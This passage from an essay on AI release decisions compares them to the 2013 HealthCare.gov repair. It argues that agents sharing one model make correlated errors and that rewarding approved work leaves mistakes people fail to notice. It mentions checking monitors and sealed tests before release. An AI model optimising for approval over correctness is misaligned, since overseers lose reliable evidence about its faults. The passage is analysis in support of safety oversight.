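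Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this worse. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and rewarding agents for work that people approve of will leave the mistakes that people fail to notice. A hundred agents running on one model may therefore provide little more independent evidence than a single agent. So agents would speed up the repair of a known fault but help much less with the decision to release.

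Science usually corrects such errors by trying an idea and seeing it fail. The ad hoc HealthCare.gov team worked this way too, and an ID patch with the wrong number of digits caused one more outage. But an AI company that releases a model may discover its mistake only after the model has caused serious harm. Its safety team could still use the methods of 2013 for parts of the job, such as checking that the monitors work on the new model and that its tests are properly sealed. But instead of setting a deadline for the release decision, the company would be safer withholding the model until the evidence meets a standard it set before seeing the results.
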